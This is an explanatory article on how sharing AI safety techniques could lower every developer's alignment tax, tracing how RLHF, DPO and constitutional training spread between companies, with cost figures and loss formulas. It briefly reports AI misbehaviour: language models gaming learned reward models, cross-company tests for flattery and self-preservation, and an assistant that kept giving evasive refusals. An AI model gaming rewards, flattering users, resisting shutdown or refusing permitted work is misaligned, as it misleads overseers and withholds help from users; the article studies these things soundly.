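# Sharing AI safety techniques to lower every developer's alignment costs

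## The alignment tax and the part of it that sharing can remove

Sharing AI safety techniques is a proposed way of making AI development safer. A developer that has worked out how to make an AI system behave as intended, or how to test whether it does, shares the result so that other developers need not work it out again. The term "safety technique" covers training methods, software tools, datasets, tests and written specifications of a model's behaviour. The proposal responds to a worry about competition among frontier developers, the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They sell to the same customers, and each could release sooner or spend less by taking less care. The idea is that more of them would take care if doing so required less time and money.

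The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes with building an aligned AI system, one that does what its developers intend, instead of an unaligned one. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, crediting the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The word "tax" is slightly misleading, because nobody collects it and much of it is not money. The *alignment tax* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between.

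Christiano says the alignment tax can be dealt with in two ways. Companies and governments can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it. Sharing extends the second approach. Research lowers the tax for whoever knows the result, and publishing the result makes the same reduction available to everyone else.

Machine-learning papers often use "alignment tax" more narrowly, to mean a drop in test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a broad set of tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026), which deals with models that reason at length before they answer, counts only the loss in reasoning performance, so a model that reasons as well after safety training as before has a tax of zero. A company deciding whether to adopt a technique also has to consider the engineering work, because a method that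 leaves every score unchanged could still occupy forty engineers for half a year.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave a fuller account in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing power, and pay for the people who judge a model's outputs. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a trained model to one that is aligned enough to release. Leike converts performance losses into money by asking how much extra computing power the aligned model needs during use to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match it, the tax is 100%.

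A technique can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* compares safe designs with their rivals on performance, cost and date. It rates proposals to train advanced AI systems to hold human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but weak on date because the training is probably hard to get right.

### Why the tax penalises care

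Suppose two companies have equally capable models and equal budgets. One spends three months and part of its budget on safety, while the other spends the same time and money making its model more capable. Customers comparing the two products can see the difference in capability far more easily than the difference in safety.

Leike expects customers who care about a capability to switch to a competitor that has not given it up. Where switching is easy, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. These competitors attracted more users, though Leike concedes that the products also differed in other ways. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a formal model of the same trade-off by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author.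 Each developer divides its spending between safety, which sets the probability of a disaster, and performance, which sets its standing against competitors, so spending more on one leaves less for the other.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies race for a prize. In each round, a company chooses either Safe development, which moves it one step forward and carries a fee, or Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps and has no immediate fee. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of stopping after the fifth and each later round, so it averages nine. The company ahead at the end wins the prize. Over nine rounds, a company that always chooses Unsafe advances 13.5 steps, compared with nine for a company that always chooses Safe. In any single round, Unsafe has the better payoff whatever the other company does. Its only drawback is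 the risk of a setback, which grows with each unsafe choice.

When people played a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), those who lagged were more likely to choose Unsafe, and players also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. The participants were playing an idealised game rather than running companies, but if companies behave at all similarly, a developer that falls behind because of the alignment tax comes under more pressure to stop doing the alignment work.

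Economists consider it well established that competition leads developers to underinvest in safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as familiar and breaks the decision to race into three components: impatience, the harm that a disaster does to others, and the contest for the prize. Sharing safety techniques doesn't directly change any of these and only lowers what developers must spend on safety.

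The alignment tax can also be negative. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training its GPT-3 language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards outputs that people prefer. The training made the model somewhat worse at question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. Human judges on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. As Leike points out, the model without RLHF was harder to work with for most uses. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt a technique like this even if they don't care about safety.

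### Discovery, adaptation and running costs

Leike's development and delay categories each mix one-off expenses with expenses that recur with every model, so his categories do not show how much of the tax sharing could remove. Dividing the tax by who bears it and how often is more useful here. The discovery cost is the one-off cost of inventing a safety technique and showing that it works, including failed attempts. The adaptation cost is another developer's one-off cost of making the published technique work on its own models. The running cost recurs every time a developer applies the technique, and consists of computing power, staff, delay and lost performance.

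Publishing a technique spares other developers most of the discovery cost. What remains is the adaptation cost, because a method that worked on one company's model may behave differently on another's, and a sensible adopter repeats some of the tests. The running cost does not change, since an hour of computing costs a rival the same no matter who invented the technique. In the race game above, a published technique might lower the fee for choosing Safe, but the half-step advantage of choosing Unsafe would remain.

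It is hard to say how the tax divides in practice because companies rarely publish the figures. Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost between 5 and 20% of what developing GPT-3 had cost, and he adds that most of this did not depend on the size of the model. Much of the cost therefore seems to be one-off, the kind that sharing can reduce. According to the same post, OpenAI took about nine months to put GPT-3 through the whole sequence of alignment training, but could later produce a fairly good model within three because it could reuse much of its data and code. That saving arose inside one company, but a rival with the same data and code might achieve a good part of it, though probably less if it had only the paper.

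Yudkowsky's early statement of the idea suggests that a large tax would remain even if developers shared their techniques. In *aligning adds time* (2017) he proposes that an aligned project will normally need at least 50% more time than a project that cuts every corner, or two years more, whichever is less. He assumes that both projects have the same ideas and methods and similar computing resources, so the careful project already has nearly everything that sharing could give it. The delays he lists come mostly from ongoing work, such as longer test phases, slower approval of changes, extra monitoring systems, and waiting for the people who must sign off on major decisions. He draws his comparisons from spacecraft, hospital equipment and secure operating systems, so the 50% is a judgement by analogy and not a measurement of any AI project. But in those fields, methods can be expensive to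 use even when they are widely known. NASA's methods for writing almost error-free code are no secret, and by Yudkowsky's account they cost a hundred times as much per line.

How much of the tax sharing can remove depends on what kind of problem alignment turns out to be. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) distinguishes "once-and-done" problems from ongoing ones. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, and engineers have applied them with very little effort ever since. Computer security is an ongoing problem because every advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax on a dangerous technology to peak while people are still doing the research, then settle at the level needed to apply what they have learned. Sharing can spread the research behind the peak over many developers, but it lowers the level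 at which the tax settles only if they share methods that take fewer resources to apply.

If alignment resembles computer security, discovery costs recur with each generation of models. Leike expects something like this, since more capable models will at some point need different techniques. Sharing could then save developers more, but only if they kept sharing.

### A worked example

To take an invented example, suppose a safety technique costs $100m to discover and $20m to apply to a new model, and another developer can adapt a published version for $10m. A developer working alone pays $120m. If it publishes the technique, a rival can get the same protection for $30m, paying $10m to adapt the technique and $20m to apply it. Publication therefore reduces what the rival saves by skipping safety from $120m to $30m.

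Next, leave everything else alone and raise the running cost to $200m.

| | Running cost $20m | Running cost $200m |
|---|---|---|
| Developer working alone | $120m | $300m |
| Rival using the published technique | $30m | $210m |
| Reduction in the rival's bill | $90m | $90m |
| Reduction as a share of the bill | 75% | 30% |

Sharing saves the rival $90m in both cases, the discovery cost less the adaptation cost, but that may not be enough to change its decision. Suppose the rival believes care is worth $50m to it, in accidents avoided and customers kept. With the low running cost, sharing cuts the total from $120m to $30m, so the rival accepts when it would otherwise have refused. With the high running cost, the total falls from $300m to $210m, and the rival still refuses. In that case, sharing would change the decision only of a rival that valued care at between $210m and $300m, and companies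 that value care so highly are not the ones people worry about.

Publication removes a smaller share of the cost when a developer uses the technique on more models. Applying the cheap version to five successive models costs $200m for a developer that discovered the technique and $110m for one that adapted it, so the share that publication removes falls from 75% for one model to 45% for five. If the technique improves the product enough that running it brings in $20m instead of costing $20m, a rival gains $10m on the first model after paying for adaptation, so it will adopt the technique even if it doesn't consider safety.

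Publishing a safety technique doesn't remove its running cost, but developers may be able to reduce that cost by using the technique only where it is needed. Ozzie Gooen's *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (June 2026) challenges the assumption that a developer pays the tax on everything its system does. If a precaution multiplies the cost of an action by a hundred, but only one action in a thousand could end in catastrophe, applying it only to those actions adds about 10% to the total. This depends on picking out the right actions. Gooen thinks some are fairly obvious, such as work on training the next frontier model, and that companies could design their processes to confine critical work to a few places, much as they let only a few employees access the bank account. A reliable way to identify these actions would itself be a safety technique worth publishing, since it would lower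 every developer's running costs.

### What developers can share, and how

A research paper explains a method and gives the evidence for it, which saves adopters most of the discovery cost. Code cuts the adaptation cost because adopters don't have to rebuild the method. Data can save more, since a developer that receives a large set of human judgements of model outputs doesn't have to pay people to produce it again. A written specification shares decisions about how a model should behave in awkward cases. Evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour, let adopters check whether their adaptation has worked. Incident reports let other developers learn about a failure without experiencing it themselves.

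Lawfare has a similar list for direct collaboration between AI companies and adds pooled computing power, which, unlike most of the other items, affects running costs. A company short of hardware could use it to run safety tests it would otherwise skip.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data and requires no new algorithm or architecture. The paper argues that developers are more likely to implement a technique if it fits easily into their existing process and only slightly reduces the model's general ability. This is reasonable, though the paper did not study adoption.

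Developers can share safety techniques through three main channels: open publication, closed groups and standing industry bodies. Open publication reaches everyone, including universities, small companies and people the developer would rather not help. A closed group restricts the material to its members. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (April 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information to detect attempts at distillation, the training of a new model on the outputs of an existing one. They were protecting their products from imitators, so the case is little evidence of how willing they are to share alignment methods, but it does show that close competitors can run such a channel when their interests coincide. Standing industry bodies are a more formal version of a closed group.

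The remaining channel is bilateral exchange. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, the two companies tested the alignment of each other's publicly available models in August 2025 and shared the results. Anthropic looked for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. Each company learned about flaws in its own models and ways to improve its tests. Learning about flaws is valuable, but it doesn't provide a training method to fix them.

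Some of what a developer knows will not spread through any of these channels, because nobody has written it down. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) notes in *Clopen AI* that a neural network's results can be hard to reproduce from the paper alone, because training settings need careful tuning and computing systems differ. People who have done the work know which settings to try first and which early signs mean trouble. They take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, and Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, describes the movement of staff and interns as an important way that ideas spread.

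Bostrom also draws on the idea of absorptive capacity from the economics of innovation, which holds that firms do original research partly to build the skill they need to keep up with the state of the art. So the $10m adaptation cost in the example applies to a company that already employs safety researchers. Although the models of a company with no safety researchers most need the technique, that company would have to hire and train researchers before it could adapt it.

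### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's paper appeared as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2016 and in *Global Policy* in 2017. It remains a natural starting point because it distinguishes kinds of openness that a developer can choose separately: source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities, and goals. Bostrom considers it clearly good for developers to be open about safety techniques, provided that the spillover into the other kinds of openness stays small. He is much more wary of the long-run effects of openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities.

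The wariness comes from the race. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same code, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them reach the front at about the same time. A leader with close competitors can't pause without risking its lead. If designing and testing the controls takes six months after the rest of the system works, a less careful developer may take the lead in that time. Accepting weaker performance is also risky. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it and stay ahead. In the terms of the worked example, delay and lost performance are both running costs, and Bostrom's case against open code and science is that such openness leaves the running cost of safety unchanged while making developers less able to bear it.

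Bostrom judges sharing safety techniques more favorably mainly because a published technique does not, on its own, give a lagging developer the leader's capabilities. He spends only a short paragraph on safety techniques as such, but gives other reasons elsewhere in the paper. One is that outsiders can correct a team's view of its system's safety. A team can fool itself about safety more easily than about abilities, because it gets much more objective feedback on abilities. Another is that safety is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so outside researchers and their funders may be more inclined than a company to work on it. These are reasons to let outsiders contribute, but they don't show that rival companies will adopt what they read, and the case for lowering everyone's alignment costs depends most on that adoption.

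Bostrom also warns in the paper that systems built from shared code and algorithms may all have the same flaw in their controls. The same concern applies to shared safety techniques. If every frontier developer relied on one published method, a way around it would work on all of their models.

The proviso about spillover is also very important. In a 2016 reply to Bostrom, Krakovna suggested that developers could respect it by releasing the code that specifies a system's goal and withholding the code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then inspect the goal without gaining the capability. RLHF doesn't allow this separation, because the same training made InstructGPT both better behaved and more appealing to customers.

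### The argument as premises

Supporters of sharing rely on five premises to conclude that publishing safety techniques makes AI development safer on the whole. Some ways this argument could fail are more serious than others. If techniques do not transfer, or developers will not share or adopt them, publication achieves little and does little harm. If developers use the savings to build AI faster, or if published safety work mostly makes models more powerful, publication could leave the world worse off.

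1. Techniques transfer. A method that works on one developer's models also works on another's, at an adaptation cost well below the cost of discovery. If adaptation cost $90m in the example instead of $10m, publication would save a rival only $10m.

2. Rivals adopt them. For enough developers, adaptation and running costs together come to less than care is worth, whether the pressure for care comes from customers, regulators or their own convictions.

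3. Developers are willing to share. *On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for the failure of this premise, and counts among its results duplicated research and the release of models that a competitor's technique would have made safer. There are more innocent reasons for silence, such as the time it takes to write a paper and the fear of helping people with bad intentions.

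4. Cheaper safety yields more safety. Developers might respond with risk compensation, taking greater risks because each risky act has become safer. In the two-company model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), faster progress in safety favours slower development of capabilities, yet an all-out race remains a possible outcome even when safety advances almost as fast as development can go.

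5. Capability spillover is smaller than the gain in safety. Capability spillover is the gain in a model's power or usefulness that comes from work published for safety. A technique that improves the product is the one that rivals are keenest to adopt, so the same property that helps to satisfy the premise about adoption puts this one in doubt.

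## How RLHF spread from one developer to the rest

RLHF is probably the best-documented case of a safety technique that spread from the researchers who published it to most of the industry. It is therefore the main evidence that such techniques can transfer between developers and that rivals can be willing to adopt them. But RLHF also improved the product, and it is less clear how far the result applies to techniques that don't.

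### How the method works

Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is, but most people can pick the better of two answers. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned such choices into a training signal. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, not language models. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. A game-playing program may need thousands of hours of practice, too much for a person to judge, so the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices and stand in for them. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

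Developers usually begin training a language model with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is a quick way to collect pairwise comparisons, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them.

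The reward model gives every answer a score, r. To relate scores to choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating strengths from paired contests. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Christiano and his co-authors compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. It does so by minimising this quantity, averaged over all the comparisons:

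loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and training changes the scores slightly in A's favor. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and training changes the scores more, in B's favor. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, a language model that trains against it for long enough can learn to give answers that score well but that people dislike. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons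 in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, then trained a language model against one and used the other as a check. The two gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher ones.

Developers limit the problem by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the original model, meaning the model as it stood before this step. Training then maximises:

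average r(answer) − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, with scores of 2 and 1, and the original model gives A 20% of the time. The best trained model gives A 40% of the time with β at 1, 65% with β at 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β at 0.1.

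### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Nathan Lambert, who has trained several open language models, traces this history in his lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). He dates the first use of RLHF on language models to 2019. OpenAI researchers applied it to summarising text in 2020. InstructGPT followed in March 2022 and Anthropic's assistant a month later. According to Lambert, OpenAI hinted that the original ChatGPT used InstructGPT's training method.

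Publication alone did not bring rapid adoption. Nearly five years passed between the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, though anyone could have used the method in that time. Bai and colleagues point out that even in 2022, Google's dialogue model LaMDA learned from absolute ratings through supervised training. Yet DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, had helped write the 2017 paper. Part of the delay was due to the language models available, since GPT-3 dates only from 2020 and earlier models made poor assistants.

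RLHF also spread early on partly because researchers changed jobs. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper at DeepMind and the InstructGPT paper at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the 2017 paper at OpenAI and on the 2022 paper at Anthropic. Because some of the inventors worked at Anthropic, its use of RLHF is poor evidence of what a rival can do with a published paper alone.

With the paper, Anthropic released its comparisons of helpful answers, which outsiders could use directly, and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. In the harmlessness data, contractors had tried to provoke the model into harmful replies. The two sets totaled about 166,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues hoped such releases would become standard practice among alignment researchers, and complained that they had not.

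### What InstructGPT cost

Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days, each the work done in a day at a million billion calculations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and RLHF took 60, together less than 2% of GPT-3's total.

That figure leaves out experimental runs and the contractors' pay. The paper describes the whole cost only as a fraction of GPT-3's, which is consistent with Leike's later guess of 5 to 20% for development as a whole.

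Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Because they preferred even the smallest InstructGPT's answers to the full-sized GPT-3's, the InstructGPT paper concludes that, for OpenAI's customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better use of money than training a larger model.

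The accompanying loss in test scores varied by test. The figures below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, which were given a few worked examples before each question.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
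| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

OpenAI mixed in the original text by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text. This worked well on the tests in the table, but less well when the prompt included no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, RLHF alone lowered the score to 13.1, and mixing in the original text raised it only to 15.2.

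At the setting OpenAI chose, mixing in the original text doubled training time but reversed much of the performance loss. The extra computing was worthwhile in this case because the 60 petaflop/s-days already include it. Raising the drift penalty instead did not restore the scores on the smallest model, even at 100 times the default.

In reporting these results, the InstructGPT paper presents RLHF as a low-tax technique and says that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

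Anthropic's experiments suggest that the alignment tax depends on model size. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their small models' scores on a wide range of tests. After RLHF, their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt included no worked examples, and about as well as before when it did, which the paper calls an "alignment bonus". A researcher with access only to small models might have concluded that RLHF reduced performance too much to be widely adopted.

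### How Meta rebuilt it

Meta's Llama 2 is a cleaner test of adoption by a rival, because its paper shares no authors with the 2017 paper, the InstructGPT paper or Anthropic's paper. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) complain that companies often fine-tune closed chatbots in ways that are neither transparent nor easy to reproduce. Their report, published 16 months after InstructGPT, explains Meta's own fine-tuning in detail.

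Much of Meta's RLHF method follows the published one. Meta took its reward-model loss from the InstructGPT paper and added a margin, so that an answer people found much better had to score much higher. It kept the penalty for drifting from the original model. It also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because Anthropic had reported that the two goals sometimes conflict.

Meta also used its rivals' data, drawing on about 356,000 preference comparisons that Anthropic and OpenAI had released. These helped Meta start training reward models while its own contractors were still working, and it kept using them afterwards because they did no visible harm. Meta trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons.

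Even so, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own. It needed fresh data because a reward model becomes less accurate as the language model's answers change. Contractors delivered new comparisons every week, and Meta used them to train better reward models and then five successive versions of the chatbot. Touvron and colleagues write that the work took several months and required considerable computing and annotation.

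The RLHF method transferred more easily than trained reward models, which were a poor substitute for a developer's own. An off-the-shelf reward model from the Open Assistant project predicted the choices of Meta's contractors 54% of the time on helpfulness and 53% on safety, compared with 50% for guessing. Meta's specialised reward models reached 63% and 65%. Meta's models had an advantage because they had learned from the same contractors' earlier choices, but that is also why a developer might want to collect its own data.

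The finished chatbot was competitive with ChatGPT. In Meta's tests, people preferred the largest Llama 2 model on 36% of prompts, preferred ChatGPT on 32.5%, and rated the two equal on 31.5%. The tests included no coding or reasoning prompts, on which Llama 2 might have done worse. Published research had saved Meta most of the cost of discovering RLHF, but adapting it still took money and skilled staff that few organisations have.

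### Cheaper versions

Open software made RLHF easier to adapt for developers smaller than Meta. TRL, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, dates from 2020, and papers such as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) still cite it. The chipmaker NVIDIA later released its own toolkit, which it described in *NeMo-Aligner* (2024). With libraries like these, a small team can start from working code and spend its time on data and settings.

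A larger saving came from changing the method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Stanford University, showed how to drop the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the known fact that the RLHF objective's best solution has a simple form. The ideal trained model's probability for each answer is the original model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

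This relationship also works in reverse. Write π for the trained model's probability of an answer and π₀ for the original model's. Then:

r(answer) = β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The extra term comes from the rescaling and would be expensive to calculate. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the loss for DPO:

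loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

The earlier example shows why this works. With β at 0.5, the probability of A rose from 20% to 65% and that of B fell from 80% to 35%. Multiplying β by the natural logarithm of each new-to-old probability ratio gives about 0.59 for A and −0.41 for B. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between the original scores of 2 and 1, so the change in the language model's probabilities is enough to calculate the score difference without a reward model.

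A developer using DPO therefore needs only a file of comparisons and a fairly ordinary training run. The language model doesn't need to generate new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. Lambert rates DPO a little lower, at about 80% or more of the final performance, but calls it far simpler and far cheaper. He says DPO dominated open models in 2024.

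DPO also strengthens the case for sharing, because publication lets outsiders look for a cheaper version of a technique. Stanford researchers, not OpenAI, found this one, and they couldn't have simplified OpenAI's method if it had been kept secret.

### Why rivals adopted it

RLHF probably spread because it made products better. Without it, a language model tends to continue the user's text instead of answering. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, while InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, wrote the story. Bai and colleagues saw little reason to deploy a model without alignment training, since an aligned one would probably be easier to use. Some critics object to RLHF because they think this usefulness sped up AI development.

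The commercial gain from RLHF was probably enough by itself to cover the costs of adapting and running it, so its adoption by nearly every developer is very weak evidence of how much they value care.

If customers don't notice a technique, its adoption depends on how much developers value care. In the earlier example with the high running cost, a developer would adopt the technique only if it valued care at more than $210m, and RLHF's success is no reason to expect many developers to value care that highly.

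RLHF's history offers a somewhat better test, because developers can train for helpfulness without training for harmlessness. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness when it trained InstructGPT. The model usually followed harmful instructions, and when researchers told it to be biased, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke into harmful replies, but people who judged helpfulness alone preferred them to models trained for both goals. Harmlessness training therefore did make models less helpful, at least with the data Anthropic had, and a company could have adopted only the helpfulness training, which was the profitable part.

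Meta paid for separate safety comparisons and a separate safety reward model for Llama 2, and it delayed the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to test it sufficiently for harmful behaviour. This is modest evidence that a rival will bear some running cost. Meta released the smaller models and the 70-billion-parameter one without waiting, so the delay probably cost it little. Even harmlessness training has some commercial value, because a chatbot that insults people or explains how to build a bomb is bad for business.

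RLHF is also a biased example, because it receives attention for having succeeded, while published techniques that nobody adopted are hard to find. A fair estimate of adoption would have to include those failures, as well as cases where a technique slowed releases or reduced performance without giving customers a visible benefit. However widely developers use RLHF, its adoption is not evidence about those cases.

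### RLHF in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training process. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer or runs the code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because they take few resources to run and are harder to game than a learned reward model. It reserves learned reward models for open-ended qualities such as helpfulness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another option for open-ended tasks, in which a language model grades each answer against written criteria.

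Developers still use preference training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a normal phase of post-training, with RLHF and DPO as standard methods. It adds that developers increasingly get the preferences from a stronger model instead of from people, as in constitutional training. Lambert thinks human preferences remain in use but develop more slowly and get less of the industry's attention.

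*Thomson* (2026), a model report, shows that a small alignment tax remains. The developers used DPO in more than one stage of post-training. After the first of these stages, they measured the largest gains in languages, reasoning, and safety and values, and small losses in coding and writing.

Part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset still saved another developer some work four years after its release. The open post-training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes an RLHF stage that uses the dataset's prompts, although training on the unfiltered set noticeably damaged coding and other abilities. The stage ignores the dataset's human judgements, which had been the expensive part, and takes all its rewards from an open reward model.

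Developers also keep most of their fresh human judgements to themselves. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. A smaller contract for such data might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, and the standard terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data. Many newcomers avoid the expense by using AI feedback or an existing reward model. Outsiders don't know what mixture of human and AI preferences went into the latest models, so they can't tell how much performance newcomers lose this way.

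Companies keep more than preference data secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop may come from new questions and companies added to the index. But training data and computing were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and both matter when estimating a technique's cost. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that, among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025.

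Anthropic rose to second place over the same period, yet its 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, *claude fable 5*, describes their training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. In 2022, OpenAI had published how many prompts it used for each stage of InstructGPT and how much compute each training run used. A developer today can find the formulas and working code for RLHF for free, but it must buy or generate most of the data and work out the right mixture itself.

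## How constitutional training and written specifications spread

In December 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes a training method that avoids many of the human judgements RLHF requires. The researchers trained an assistant to avoid harm using a short list of principles in ordinary English, which they called a constitution, instead of human labels showing which answers were harmful.

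Yuntao Bai had also led Anthropic's RLHF paper earlier that year, and the new method was partly a response to a fault in the old one. Contractors had rewarded the earlier assistant for dodging provocative questions. After an objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic wanted an assistant that would still refuse such requests but explain why.

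### One request from start to finish

Constitutional training starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Anthropic's software then tells the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that reply. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When told to rewrite its reply, the model advises against hacking the wifi and mentions legal trouble.

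The software places the rewritten reply directly after the user's question, as if it were the model's first reply. The result has the same format as the original exchange, so the software can repeat the steps. Anthropic ran four rounds for each request and drew one of 16 principles at random in each round. It then trained a model that had only learned to predict text on the rewritten replies from every round, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary questions.

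Reinforcement learning comes next. The newly trained model writes two answers to the wifi request, and another model judges them. Suppose answer A declines and suggests asking the neighbour for the password, while answer B declines and calls the user a criminal. The judge receives the conversation, both answers and a principle, such as choosing the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The software takes the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word and rescales them to add up to 100%, so 30% and 10% become 75% and 25%.

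These percentages train the reward model. In RLHF a person simply picks A or B, but here the target is a probability p, and the loss becomes:

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The loss is smallest when σ(d) equals p, which happens at d = log(p / (1 − p)). If p is 75%, the reward model learns to score A about 1.1 higher than B. If the software had recorded a plain win for A, p would be 1 and training would keep pushing the two scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results from the probabilities than from plain wins, and they suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly accurate.

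The researchers also let the judge reason step by step before choosing. This made larger models better judges, but the reasoning usually included an explicit choice, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 100%. The researchers therefore restricted them to between 40% and 60%, which limits the gap in scores to about 0.4. Without that limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

The rest of the process is the same as in RLHF. One reward model learns from the judge's harmlessness comparisons and human helpfulness comparisons, and its scores serve as the reward for training the assistant.

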